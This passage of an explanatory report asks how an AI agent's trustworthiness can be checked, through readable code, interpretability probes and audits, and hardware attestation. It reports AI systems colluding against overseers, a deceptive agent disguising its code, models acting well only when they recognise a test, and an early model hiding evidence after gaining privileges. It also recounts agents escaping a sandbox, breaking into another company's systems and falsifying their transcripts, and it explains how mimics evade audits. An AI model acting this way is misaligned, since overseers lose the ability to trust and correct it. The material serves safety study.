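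One of Tennenholtz's programs, now known as CliqueBot, avoids this problem by comparing the opponent's code with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots earn 2 each. If one owner switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the new program can earn at most 0. Neither owner gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium.

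A mimic cannot fool CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If a mimic copied most of CliqueBot's code and added some reassuring comments, CliqueBot would still defect against it. To pass, it would have to copy every character, including the lines that make CliqueBot cooperate, and it would then no longer be a mimic. Robson's secret handshake failed in the prisoner's dilemma because an agent could give the handshake and then defect. CliqueBot's handshake is its whole program, so an agent cannot copy it without also copying the behaviour.

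But CliqueBot rejects nearly every opponent. A renamed variable or an extra space makes it defect, and two honest programmers working separately would almost never write identical code. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) cite an earlier objection that exact matching is too fragile for practical use, and study programs that look at what the opponent's code does.

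### Cooperating only on proof

DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. The search covers every proof up to a maximum length, *k*. If DupocBot finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects.

No opponent can exploit DupocBot, because it cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent will cooperate. In a sound proof system every provable statement is true, so no such proof exists for an opponent that will defect. The opponent's name, comments, past conduct and programming language make no difference, because the proof concerns only what its code will do in this encounter.

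The outcome is less obvious when two DupocBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to create an endless chain that no finite proof could contain. Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and around 95% expected the proof search to fail and both programs to defect.

In fact, two DupocBots cooperate if *k* is large enough. The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Suppose a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it had a proof. Löb's theorem says that the system can then prove the statement outright. Mutual cooperation between DupocBots is a statement of this kind, since a short enough proof of it would lead both programs to find the proof and cooperate. The argument goes roughly as follows:

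1. Construct a sentence that refers to itself: "If the agents can verify this sentence, they will both cooperate."
2. Suppose the agents can verify it. They can then also verify that they have done so, and by combining the two they can verify that both will cooperate.
3. Each DupocBot cooperates once it has verified that the other will. So if the agents can verify the sentence, they cooperate. This is exactly what the sentence states, so it is true.
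4. The first three steps are themselves a verification of the sentence, so the agents do cooperate.

The same reasoning can also produce mutual defection. Two CupodBots ("cooperate unless proof of defection") with a large *k* defect against each other because each finds a proof that both will defect. This happens even though CupodBot gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt and sounds friendlier than DupocBot.

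Duclaux and colleagues solved an open problem by showing that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code produces CupodBot, and the same swap turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. CupodBot therefore loses to DupocBot, and it also fails to cooperate with copies of itself. At least among these programs, an agent does better by requiring proof of cooperation before it cooperates than by requiring proof of defection before it defects.

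This strictness hurts some honest agents, because DupocBot defects against any opponent whose code is too complicated to analyse within the limit, even one that would cooperate. Critch and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because it rewards people for writing agents whose cooperation is easy to verify. A more practical difficulty is that searching for a proof by checking every string in alphabetical order takes exponentially longer as the proof gets longer. The researchers point out that the programs would finish in a fraction of a second if they started with a proof that someone had already written. A seller could likewise supply a proof with its agent, since checking a proof takes much less work than finding one.

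### Seeing only part of a program

A customer rarely sees an agent's entire program. Duclaux and colleagues therefore extended the theory to partial transparency, where each program receives only a set of probabilities about which program it is facing. Their modified DupocBot adds up the probabilities of the possible opponents that it can prove would cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called its caution. With a caution of 0.8, the total must be at least 80%. This version can be exploited, because the real opponent may be one that was assigned a low probability.

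The researchers simulated a prisoner's dilemma with a library of eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. Programs that earned more than average became more common. With full transparency, all 1,000 populations reached complete cooperation from random starting mixtures. DupocBot survived in every one, usually alongside the unconditional cooperator and a program that cooperates with any program that cooperates with unconditional cooperators. When the researchers added two hostile programs, one of which cooperates with every program except DupocBot, 97.5% of populations still reached full cooperation.

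They then varied how much each program could learn about its opponent. They defined the transparency level as the share of the uncertainty about an opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits, so a level of 50% corresponds to 1.5 bits. Behavioural signals tended to mix up programs that act alike, while signals based on code structure tended to mix up programs that are written alike. The table gives the lowest transparency level at which full cooperation became an equilibrium.

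| Caution | Behavioural signal | Code-structure signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 7% |
| 0.6 | 29% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 44% | 37% |
| 0.8 | 48% | 57% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 79% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, mutual defection was the only equilibrium at 47% transparency, but at 48% every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below the thresholds, populations settled on mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled instead.

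The pattern matters more than the exact figures, which depend on this particular library and on the assumption that all eight programs are equally likely. The outcomes of a few pairings also depend on an unsolved problem about the lengths of proofs, and the table assumes one answer to it. Under the other answer, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but each level of caution no longer has a single threshold.

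A more general theorem in the paper covers games in which each player can always change what its program does without changing what the other player observes. The equilibrium outcomes (leaving aside random choices between programs) are then exactly those of the ordinary game, so both sides defect in the prisoner's dilemma. How much of an agent a customer can see therefore matters less than whether the visible part would look different if the agent were going to betray her. She could read 99% of the code and learn nothing useful if the operator can put the betrayal in the other 1%. Duclaux and colleagues give behavioural testing as an example, which fits Santos-Grueiro's result about agents that can recognise a test.

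Duclaux and colleagues worry about cooperation between AI systems because some safety methods rely on one system to check another, and the two could collude against the people overseeing them. Their experiments use cooperation to represent this collusion, and greater transparency made it easier. Transparency could also help agents collude in a market. CliqueBot cooperates with its copies regardless of what they do to anyone else, and defecting tax agents could inspect one another to find reliable partners for selling bank records. Being readable helps safe agents most when their customers can also read them.

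In an earlier paper, *Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues considered agents that see only a single number, which measures how similar they are to each other, and can cooperate when it is high enough. They proved that, with a suitable measure of similarity, this allows the same cooperative outcomes as full transparency. However, a mimic must not be able to score highly on the measure. A fraudster could slightly alter an honest agent to make one whose code is 99.9% similar and which differs only in what it does with bank records. Comparing the agents' decisions would be better, as long as the comparison includes decisions about whether to betray someone.

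### What happened when people tried it

In 2013, the online forum LessWrong held a tournament for programs that could read each other's code. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) lists 21 entries, each playing a single round against every other. Some used elaborate strategies, but the three with the highest scores ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. The winner was biased towards defecting.

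Luck had a lot to do with this. Three entries that always cooperated were functionally identical but finished with 24, 26 and 28 points. A reader later ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores. The original winner dropped to third, and the other two random programs to sixth and seventh. The rerun still gave little evidence that mutual understanding wins. The new leader defected against everyone except the three unconditional cooperators. The program in second place was designed to imitate opponents that passed a further check, but in the original tournament it defected against every opponent.

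Some entries also relied on superficial signs. According to another reader's analysis, the program that finished last cooperated with this universal defector because the defector's code contained the word "quine", a term for a program that reproduces its own source code. The word presumably suggested a sophisticated program looking for partners, but anyone could include it, just as anyone can write "safety-trained" in an agent's listing.

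Participants had difficulty partly because they had limited time and an unfamiliar programming language. But Glass argues in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) that formally verifying an arbitrary program written by an adversary is hopeless in practice. The proof-based successes involve small programs that people designed for the purpose.

Language models have since made it easier to read ordinary code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini, the most accurate model they tested, was right 88% of the time. When the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, o4-mini was still right 84% of the time, so it was relying mostly on the code's logic rather than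 the names. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

The researchers next had agents based on the Chinese model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. One type of agent was told only to maximise its score, another to do so cooperatively and without deceiving its opponent, and a third to mislead its opponent where that would help. Each match had ten stages. At every stage, each agent read its opponent's previous program and then wrote a new one, and the new programs could also inspect each other as they ran.

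The agents played two games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earned each agent 3 points a round and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector earned 5 and its partner 0. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid and gain a point for every coin they collect, but when a player takes a coin of the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points.

Cooperative, deceptive and purely score-maximising agents all generally scored highest against cooperative agents. The deceptive and score-maximising agents exploited cooperative agents only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. Cooperative agents protected themselves mainly by writing defences against what they had seen in the opponent's last program. Programs inspected each other's code most at the first stage and much less afterwards, when past behaviour seems to have been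 a more convenient guide, even though the code was fully visible.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average scores to model which types of agent would last in a population where successful types spread. In the Coin Game, the score-maximising agents took over from every starting point. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones, and the result depended on which was more common at the start. Readable code allowed cooperation to survive but did not rule out deception. Cooperation probably had an advantage in the prisoner's dilemma because good cooperative strategies for it are short and well known, and the language model had no doubt seen many of them in training.

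One deceptive agent's plan shows how someone might make readable code misleading. In the Coin Game, the agent planned to predict its opponent's next move and choose the best reply. It would reuse the opponent's own helper functions so that the code looked "harmless and familiar", add a simple decoy function that never affected the outcome, and describe the result as a slightly improved version of an ordinary strategy. The finished program did reuse the opponent's functions and gave the scoring step a bland name, but it left out the decoy and the false description. A careful reader could have worked out what it did, because even obscure code, though harder to read, has to contain the instructions that the program follows.

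If a language model is going to summarize an opponent's code anyway, players could exchange written strategies instead. Glass tested this with nine strategies, each a short document. In each encounter, one player read the other's document and decided whether to split a sum equally or keep it all, and then the two swapped roles. Claude Opus 4.6 made each decision by reading both documents and following the deciding player's. Sharing with anyone who would share in return scored highest, at about 59. Always sharing scored 48, and always taking scored 40. Two other models judged the same encounters and agreed with more than 96% of the decisions.

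This works because the judge carries out each document as written, so nobody can publish one strategy and follow another. Glass notes that the mechanism would change if participants deliberately misrepresented their strategies. The woman choosing a tax agent normally faces such misrepresentation. A written promise to share only with honest partners is no more reliable than the other claims in a listing unless something forces the agent to keep it.

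### Neural weights are not readable code

Duclaux and colleagues include model weights among the things that could serve as a program in their theory, but acknowledge that much work remains to get from small programs to large language models. Weights determine how a model responds to an input, just as code determines what a program does, so in principle CliqueBot and DupocBot both have counterparts for neural networks.

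CliqueBot's counterpart compares cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that anyone can calculate from a file. Identical files always have the same hash, and changing a single parameter produces a completely different one. If two weight files have matching hashes, they are for all practical purposes the same file, so nobody has to compare their billions of parameters directly.

A match does not show that either file is safe, since two copies of a model that sells bank records also match. CliqueBot could trust its copies because the identical text included the rule for cooperating and because both players faced the same choice. A customer's agent and a tax preparer face different choices, even if they run on the same weights. The customer's agent never has to decide what to do with someone else's bank records, so its own good conduct is weak evidence of how the tax preparer will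 behave. The tax preparer may also have different instructions.

A hash is more useful for linking an agent to evidence about its model. If Gray Swan published the hash of an open-weight model along with its test results, a customer could check whether a file offered under that model's name was the one Gray Swan tested. She would still need proof that the operator runs that file rather than just quoting its hash, which attestation is meant to provide.

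Exact matching is also as fragile for weights as for code. Any further training changes the hash, whether it weakens the model's safety training or teaches the model this year's tax rules. So does compressing the model to run on cheaper hardware. Many safe agents will therefore fail to match, and a mimic that uses the original weights with dishonest instructions will still pass.

Suppose that half of all agents are safe, and that 40% of safe agents and 30% of defecting agents run the original weights. By the earlier formula, a match raises the probability that an agent is safe from 0.5 to only 0.57, which is below the 0.6 the customer needs before she should hire anyone. A looser test that accepted nearly identical weights would admit more of the honest operators, but also a fraudster who needed only a little retraining.

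The counterpart of DupocBot would try to prove from the weights that the agent will not betray its customer. This is much harder than proving something about a page of code. A reader can search a program for a line that sends data to an outside address. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is a 200-gigabyte list of numbers, and no single number stands for an intention to keep or break a promise. The model's behaviour comes from all of them acting together on a particular input. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner draw the same contrast between code, which people can inspect and test, and opaque neural weights. Methods for finding meaningful patterns in a model's internal computations may narrow the gap, but they do not currently turn weights into something like source code.

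It is also hard to specify what to prove outside the prisoner's dilemma, where "the opponent cooperates" has an exact meaning. "This agent will not misuse my records" covers countless actions in circumstances nobody has listed. A customer who insisted on a proof, as DupocBot does, would avoid being cheated, but she would also hire no agents, so safe agents would gain nothing from being safe.

Even someone who fully understood an agent's weights would not know its instructions, tools or memory. An honest model may pass records to a tool that sells them, and neither the weights nor the conversation would show this. A customer would also have to inspect the instructions before every job, and honest operators may have good reasons to withhold them, since they can include private business information, such as the lowest price the agent will accept.

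Many customers cannot inspect an agent's weights, because the developers of the strongest models generally keep them secret to protect their business and to prevent theft or misuse. The agents that are easiest to inspect are those with open weights, which are also the easiest for a fraudster to alter. However, an inspector can run an open-weights model privately, as often as necessary and without the operator's cooperation. This lets the inspector test far more situations than any customer would encounter, though the model may still behave differently when it recognises a test.

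### Behaviour that inspection cannot find

Even with more computing power and better tools, inspectors may be unable to find everything hidden in a set of weights. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant some behaviours in it that no feasible inspection would detect. For inspectors who have the weights, and not just the model's answers, the proof covers only certain simple kinds of network. It also concerns deliberately planted behaviour, so it doesn't imply that faults which arise by accident in training are equally well hidden. But a fraudster who wants to sell a mimic would have a reason to plant such behaviour.

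In 2024, Goldwasser and another group of colleagues partly answered this result by showing that a user can sometimes remove the effect of a planted behaviour without detecting it. Their method needs only the model's answers, not its weights, but its guarantees apply when the correct answers follow certain mathematical patterns, such as a linear or polynomial function of the input. The calculations on a tax return might come close to such a pattern in places, but the decision to keep a customer's bank records private does not.

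## Interpretability as evidence of an agent's disposition

People can't tell whether an agent is trustworthy by reading its billions of weights, but the computations that the weights carry out may follow recognisable patterns. Interpretability research tries to relate these patterns to concepts, goals or behaviour. It is an attractive defence against mimicry because an agent's internal computations may be harder to fake than its words and actions. Santos-Grueiro argues that distinguishing between agents that pass the same tests would require this kind of evidence, which goes beyond their inputs and outputs.

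### What a check would have to show

Suppose an inspector could watch the dishonest tax agent's computations while it prepares a return. If no buyer for the bank records has turned up, the inspector may find no deceptive thought, because the agent is just doing the customer's taxes. Its disposition concerns what it would do if a buyer turned up and nobody was likely to trace the leak. Before one agent could rely on an interpretability check of another, the check would have to show that the other agent is unlikely to defect in situations like that one, including those nobody has tried.

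The inspector could stage the temptation and look for signs that the agent is planning to defect or has recognised the staging, but this covers only the temptations the inspector thinks of. Searching the model for whatever would make it respond to a buyer could cover more, but requires a good understanding of how the model makes decisions. Someone could also monitor the agent's computations on every job and stop it when it starts to defect. This requires no prediction, but the monitoring has to be running when the agent is tempted, and the agent's own operator is in the best position to run it.

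### Tools for reading activations

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. These numbers are called activations. They change with the text, whereas the weights stay the same. The simplest tool for reading them is a probe, which an inspector builds in three steps:

1. Run the model on examples that people have labelled, such as honest and dishonest answers, and record the activations.
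2. Train a small classifier to separate the two groups. It typically multiplies each number by a coefficient and adds up the results.
3. Do the same calculation on new activations, and raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, built probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), they report a clear internal signal that accompanies the cheating and lets probes catch it in real time. A probe like this could expose an agent that cheats while writing nothing suspicious. But the inspector needs labelled examples of the behaviour the probe is meant to detect, and a probe that finds nothing suggests only that the agent wasn't cheating on the work it was doing at the time.

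Researchers use other tools to try to list what a model represents without knowing in advance what to look for. They largely gave up on studying individual neurons, the small units inside a network that each output a single number, because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers turned instead to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Researchers can label a feature, for example as "criticism of government", by looking at the text that triggers it. An inspector can then check whether any worrying features appear while the model answers ordinary questions.

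A newer tool describes activations in whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models together at Anthropic. One turns an activation into a written explanation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. The models get more reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original.

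When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, these explanations revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. An agent that mimics trustworthiness by behaving well only when it recognises a test could pass every test, but its activations could still reveal the mimicry. In another Anthropic investigation, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain privileges it was not supposed to have, then removed the evidence. The explanations described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

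In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether explanations of a model's activations reveal things that the model doesn't report when asked. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, guess facts about a writer, such as native language. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, the model guessed better from explanations of its own activations than from the writer's text.

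The explanations also contain many false claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) attributes this to the tool's training, which rewards explanations for including enough information to rebuild the activation but does not penalise false additions. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, and accuracy improved substantially. But the judge in that stage could verify only claims about the text the model was reading, not claims about the model's motives.

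Their most important result for judging dispositions is about what a model would have done in different circumstances. They showed Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again to find out whether the mark had misled it. A judge then tried to tell whether it had from an explanation of the model's activations. The judge's accuracy improved early in the tool's training and then plateaued, and none of their changes to the tool helped.

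Bazzani and Mossing also cite an earlier comparison by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, which found that several tools for reading activations, including this one, were no better than transcripts alone for predicting whether a change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. One of several possible explanations is that activations contain little information about what a model would do in other circumstances. This would fit the fact that activations record the model's current computation. If so, an inspector cannot learn much about how a model would respond to a temptation from activations recorded when the temptation was absent.

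### Searching for a planted goal

In an alignment audit, investigators search a model for a hidden goal or habit. In a 2025 Anthropic exercise, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

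The three successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it questions. Four teams are too few to show how much the weights helped. The training data also contributed to the teams' success, and the operator of a mimic would be unlikely to share it. In another game that year, investigators who could only question the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

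Human teams cannot play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. *AuditBench* therefore uses an AI investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They made four versions of the model for each behaviour, using either fictional documents describing the behaviour or example conversations displaying it, and either milder or stronger training not to confess. This produced 56 models. The investigator questioned a model, sometimes with an extra tool, then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. It succeeded if any of them was right.

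With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a helper model write many varied openings of documents, which the model under investigation continued as plain text instead of replying as an assistant. This doesn't involve looking inside the model or require its weights, but it does require more control over the model's input than the customer of a hosted agent usually has.

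Tools that read or altered activations helped less, and only on some models. The table shows the average change in success when the investigator had one of these tools in addition to ordinary conversation.

| How the behaviour was planted | Milder training not to confess | Stronger training not to confess |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional documents | up 6.7 points | down 3.5 points |
| Example conversations | about the same | down 3.8 points |

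A tool can lower the success rate by distracting the investigator. One tool altered a model's activations to make it more honest, but the model often confessed to faults it did not have, and the overall success rate fell to 22.3%. In other cases the investigator had good evidence and didn't use it. In a model that cheated on coding tests, a sparse autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might well have followed up on such evidence, so the results probably understate what the tools can do.

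They can also help considerably in some cases. With conversation alone, the investigator discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 15 with each of two of the tools that work only through prompts.

Every model in *AuditBench* had a planted, hidden behaviour, and the investigator could not conclude that a model had none. The benchmark therefore measures how often an audit finds a planted behaviour but not how often it would wrongly flag a safe agent, and anyone deciding whether to trust an agent needs both rates.

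In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether examining a model's internals helps to predict its behaviour in new situations. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules. In one scenario, a model decides whether to violate a safety policy after reading ten facts about its situation. A hidden rule might be to violate the policy when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. An AI investigator saw 10 of a model's decisions and had to predict its decisions in 90 other cases.

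Some models explained their decisions truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a false rule. When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any tool that looked inside the model. When explanations were false or missing, the best internal tools, which estimate how strongly each fact influenced the decision, raised the accuracy of predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and attempts to trace the model's computation step by step gave no reliable benefit. They mostly identified the facts the model was reading rather than those that determined its answer.

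Zhong and colleagues also prove that any such tool can raise the best achievable accuracy in predicting the model's next decision by at most √(*I*/2), where *I* is the information that the tool's output adds about that decision beyond what the investigator already knows from past decisions and explanations. So a tool may describe a model's activity in great detail and still be useless for predicting defection, if none of the detail bears on the decision to defect.

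### Planted goals and dispositions that arise in training

Researchers plant goals in models so that they know what an audit should find, but real dispositions may not resemble planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit. Brief training for one narrow purpose tends to change a small, readable part of a model, whereas a bad disposition that emerges from long training on many tasks may be more spread out.

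Planting rules in models can also make audits look harder than they are. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined some of the models from *Pando*. The original training had damaged them, cutting their scores for general conversation to about 86% of the unmodified model's. They planted the same rules again in 80 models, using a gentler method.

Results from the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into likely output words, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In a separate set of 19 models with planted quirks, the logit lens also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). These are correlations, but they suggest that some of the disappointing results in *Pando* came from damaged test models rather than weak tools.

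Planted goals are quite realistic for one kind of mimic. A fraudster who retrains an open-weight model to betray customers is doing roughly what these researchers did, and an inspector can compare the altered model with the original. Shone and Dunlap (2026) made this comparison neuron by neuron in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* and found that it helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an AI investigator compared activations before and after retraining. It identified the subject of the retraining significantly more accurately than investigators who relied on prompts.

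An inspector who finds that an agent's weights differ from the original model's still has to interpret the difference, because honest operators retrain models too. If a mimic runs on the original weights with dishonest instructions, the inspector will find no difference.

### When a check becomes a gate

Suppose 1,000 agents apply to join a marketplace, and 100 of them are mimics. An interpretability check flags 90% of the mimics and 5% of the safe agents. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured them for real agents.

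| | Safe agents | Mimics | Share that are mimics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| After a check that catches 90% of mimics | 855 | 10 | 1.2% |
| After a check that catches 50% of mimics | 855 | 50 | 5.5% |

The better check cuts the share of mimics from 10% to 1.2% among accepted agents, but a third of the 135 agents it rejects are safe. If only 10 of the 1,000 agents were mimics, the check would flag about 50 safe agents and 9 mimics, so a marketplace that banned everyone flagged would mostly ban honest operators.

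If the marketplace admits only agents that pass, the check may become less effective even if nobody changes it and no mimic knows how it works. Suppose it always catches 80 of the 100 mimics and catches the other 20 half the time. It catches 90 in total, but the ten that pass are all of the harder kind to catch. They win business and their operators run more copies, while the operators of the rejected mimics give up or imitate an agent that passed. If another 100 mimics apply later, they may all be of the harder kind, in which case 50 will pass.

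In the running example, customers would barely notice the change. The average value to a customer of trusting an agent that passed would fall from 3.88 to 3.45 as the share of mimics among such agents rose from 1.2% to 5.5%. But mimics that apply would earn 2.5 on average instead of 0.5, compared with 2.85 for safe agents. If the check caught fewer than 43% of mimics, mimics would earn more than safe agents and multiply.

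Training can weaken a check faster than selection among finished agents does, because training repeatedly adjusts a model towards whatever earns a reward. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind caution developers against using a monitor as a training signal in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), because the AI could learn to hide bad behaviour instead of dropping it. People can also deliberately train models in ways that degrade such checks, and *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that auditors missed a planted loyalty unless they already knew whom it favoured.

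An inspector can slow the decline by keeping the details of the check private, changing them from time to time and limiting how often an operator can reapply. The limit matters because a mimic with a 10% chance of passing each attempt has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. The inspector could also keep one method out of the admission decision and use it only to estimate how many mimics get through. That method would be under much less selection pressure, so it could reveal that the main check was failing.

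### Interpretability in late 2026

In Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, Shah and colleagues relied mainly on training models well and on restricting and monitoring what they can do, and listed interpretability among the techniques that could strengthen these defences. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the company's interpretability team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on specific practical problems. They wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", meaning the behaviour of large models acting as agents in complex environments.

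Research in autumn 2026 gave more grounds for optimism about interpreting individual neurons. In October, Nick Cammarata (2026) of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence against doing so. For example, the neuron that responded to cats and cars was detecting a V shape that both have. In preliminary audits of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

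In a companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well short descriptions of neurons work. They gave a judge model a neuron's description, passages that activated the neuron, and passages chosen at random. The judge could tell the two kinds of passage apart with 95% accuracy. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons contribute to a model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that facts are usually spread across many neurons, but those neurons generally represent related concepts, so a researcher can still read them.

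Others doubt that this amounts to understanding a model. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes several sceptics of Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal workings.

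The two sides are partly measuring different things. Someone can know what nearly every neuron responds to without knowing how they combine to produce a decision. The combinations also grow with the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a researcher writing as inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word or piece of a word to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. An inspector therefore has many more parts to account for when explaining a large model's decision.

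None of these studies involved predicting whether a model would betray someone. Better descriptions of neurons should eventually help with such predictions, especially if an inspector can find the neurons that respond when the model is unobserved and trace their effects. But a model the size of Qwen3-32B has more than a million neurons, so if even 2% were unexplained, that would be tens of thousands of neurons.

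According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted its main aim from fully understanding how models work to research that could improve safety within about 18 months, including monitoring for misaligned intentions that a model doesn't put into words. One reason for the change is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

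This kind of monitoring played little part in the investigation of one of the year's most serious incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to James Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, later spent six days at OpenAI. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning, although the agents had researched how to falsify their transcripts and had altered parts of roughly 7% of those METR evaluated. The investigators could not query the main model involved, and METR's 91-page report does not mention interpretability or activations.

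The woman choosing a tax agent has even less access than those investigators did, because she cannot record either agent's activations. The most she could get from interpretability today is an inspector's report on a particular set of weights.

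## Attestation that the inspected model is the one running

An inspector's report on a set of weights helps a customer only if the agent she hires runs those weights. Attestation is meant to show that it does. An attestation is a statement, signed by hardware or a third party, about what an agent is or how it was checked.

### One agent, from audit to session

Take the safe tax preparer in the running example, and suppose that its operator trained an open-weight model further on this year's tax rules. Showing the woman's agent that an auditor has examined the result takes four steps:

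1. An auditor tests the weight file, calculates its hash, and signs a statement containing the hash, the tests and the results.
2. The operator loads the file on a machine with protected hardware.
3. The woman's agent sends the machine a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. The hardware signs a report containing the nonce, the hash of the loaded file, and the key that encrypts the current connection.
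4. The woman's agent checks both signatures, the nonce and the key, and confirms that the two hashes match. Only then does it send her bank records.

Each signer signs the statement with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Changing a single character of the statement invalidates the signature.

| Link | What it proves | Whom the customer must trust | What a mimic could still do |
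|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's statement | This auditor reported these results for this file | The auditor | Behave well during the audit, or show only favourable audits |
| Hardware report | A protected machine loaded a file with this hash | The chip maker, and the author of the software that calculates the hash | Give the audited model dishonest instructions or tools |
| Nonce and connection key | The report is new and belongs to this connection | The designers of the connection protocol | Exploit a flaw in the protocol to divert the data to another machine |
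| Matching hashes | The auditor and the machine had the same file | Nobody new | Swap in another model after the check, unless the software prevents it or the customer asks again |

Developers can also sign model files when they publish them. The signature shows that a file came from that developer and that nobody has altered it since. A fraudster cannot put the developer's signature on a retrained model, but can sign the model under another name. And a signed file on a website is no evidence of which model an agent is running.

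### How protected hardware identifies a model

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates a computation from everything else on the machine, including software that the machine's owner controls. In remote attestation, the chip hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key tied to that chip. The chip maker vouches for the key and can revoke it.

The customer then needs to know which hash to expect. If the software is public, she can calculate the hash herself. If it is secret, its developer has to tell her the hash. She can then confirm only that something with that hash is running (Imamura, 2026, *Attestable Audit*).

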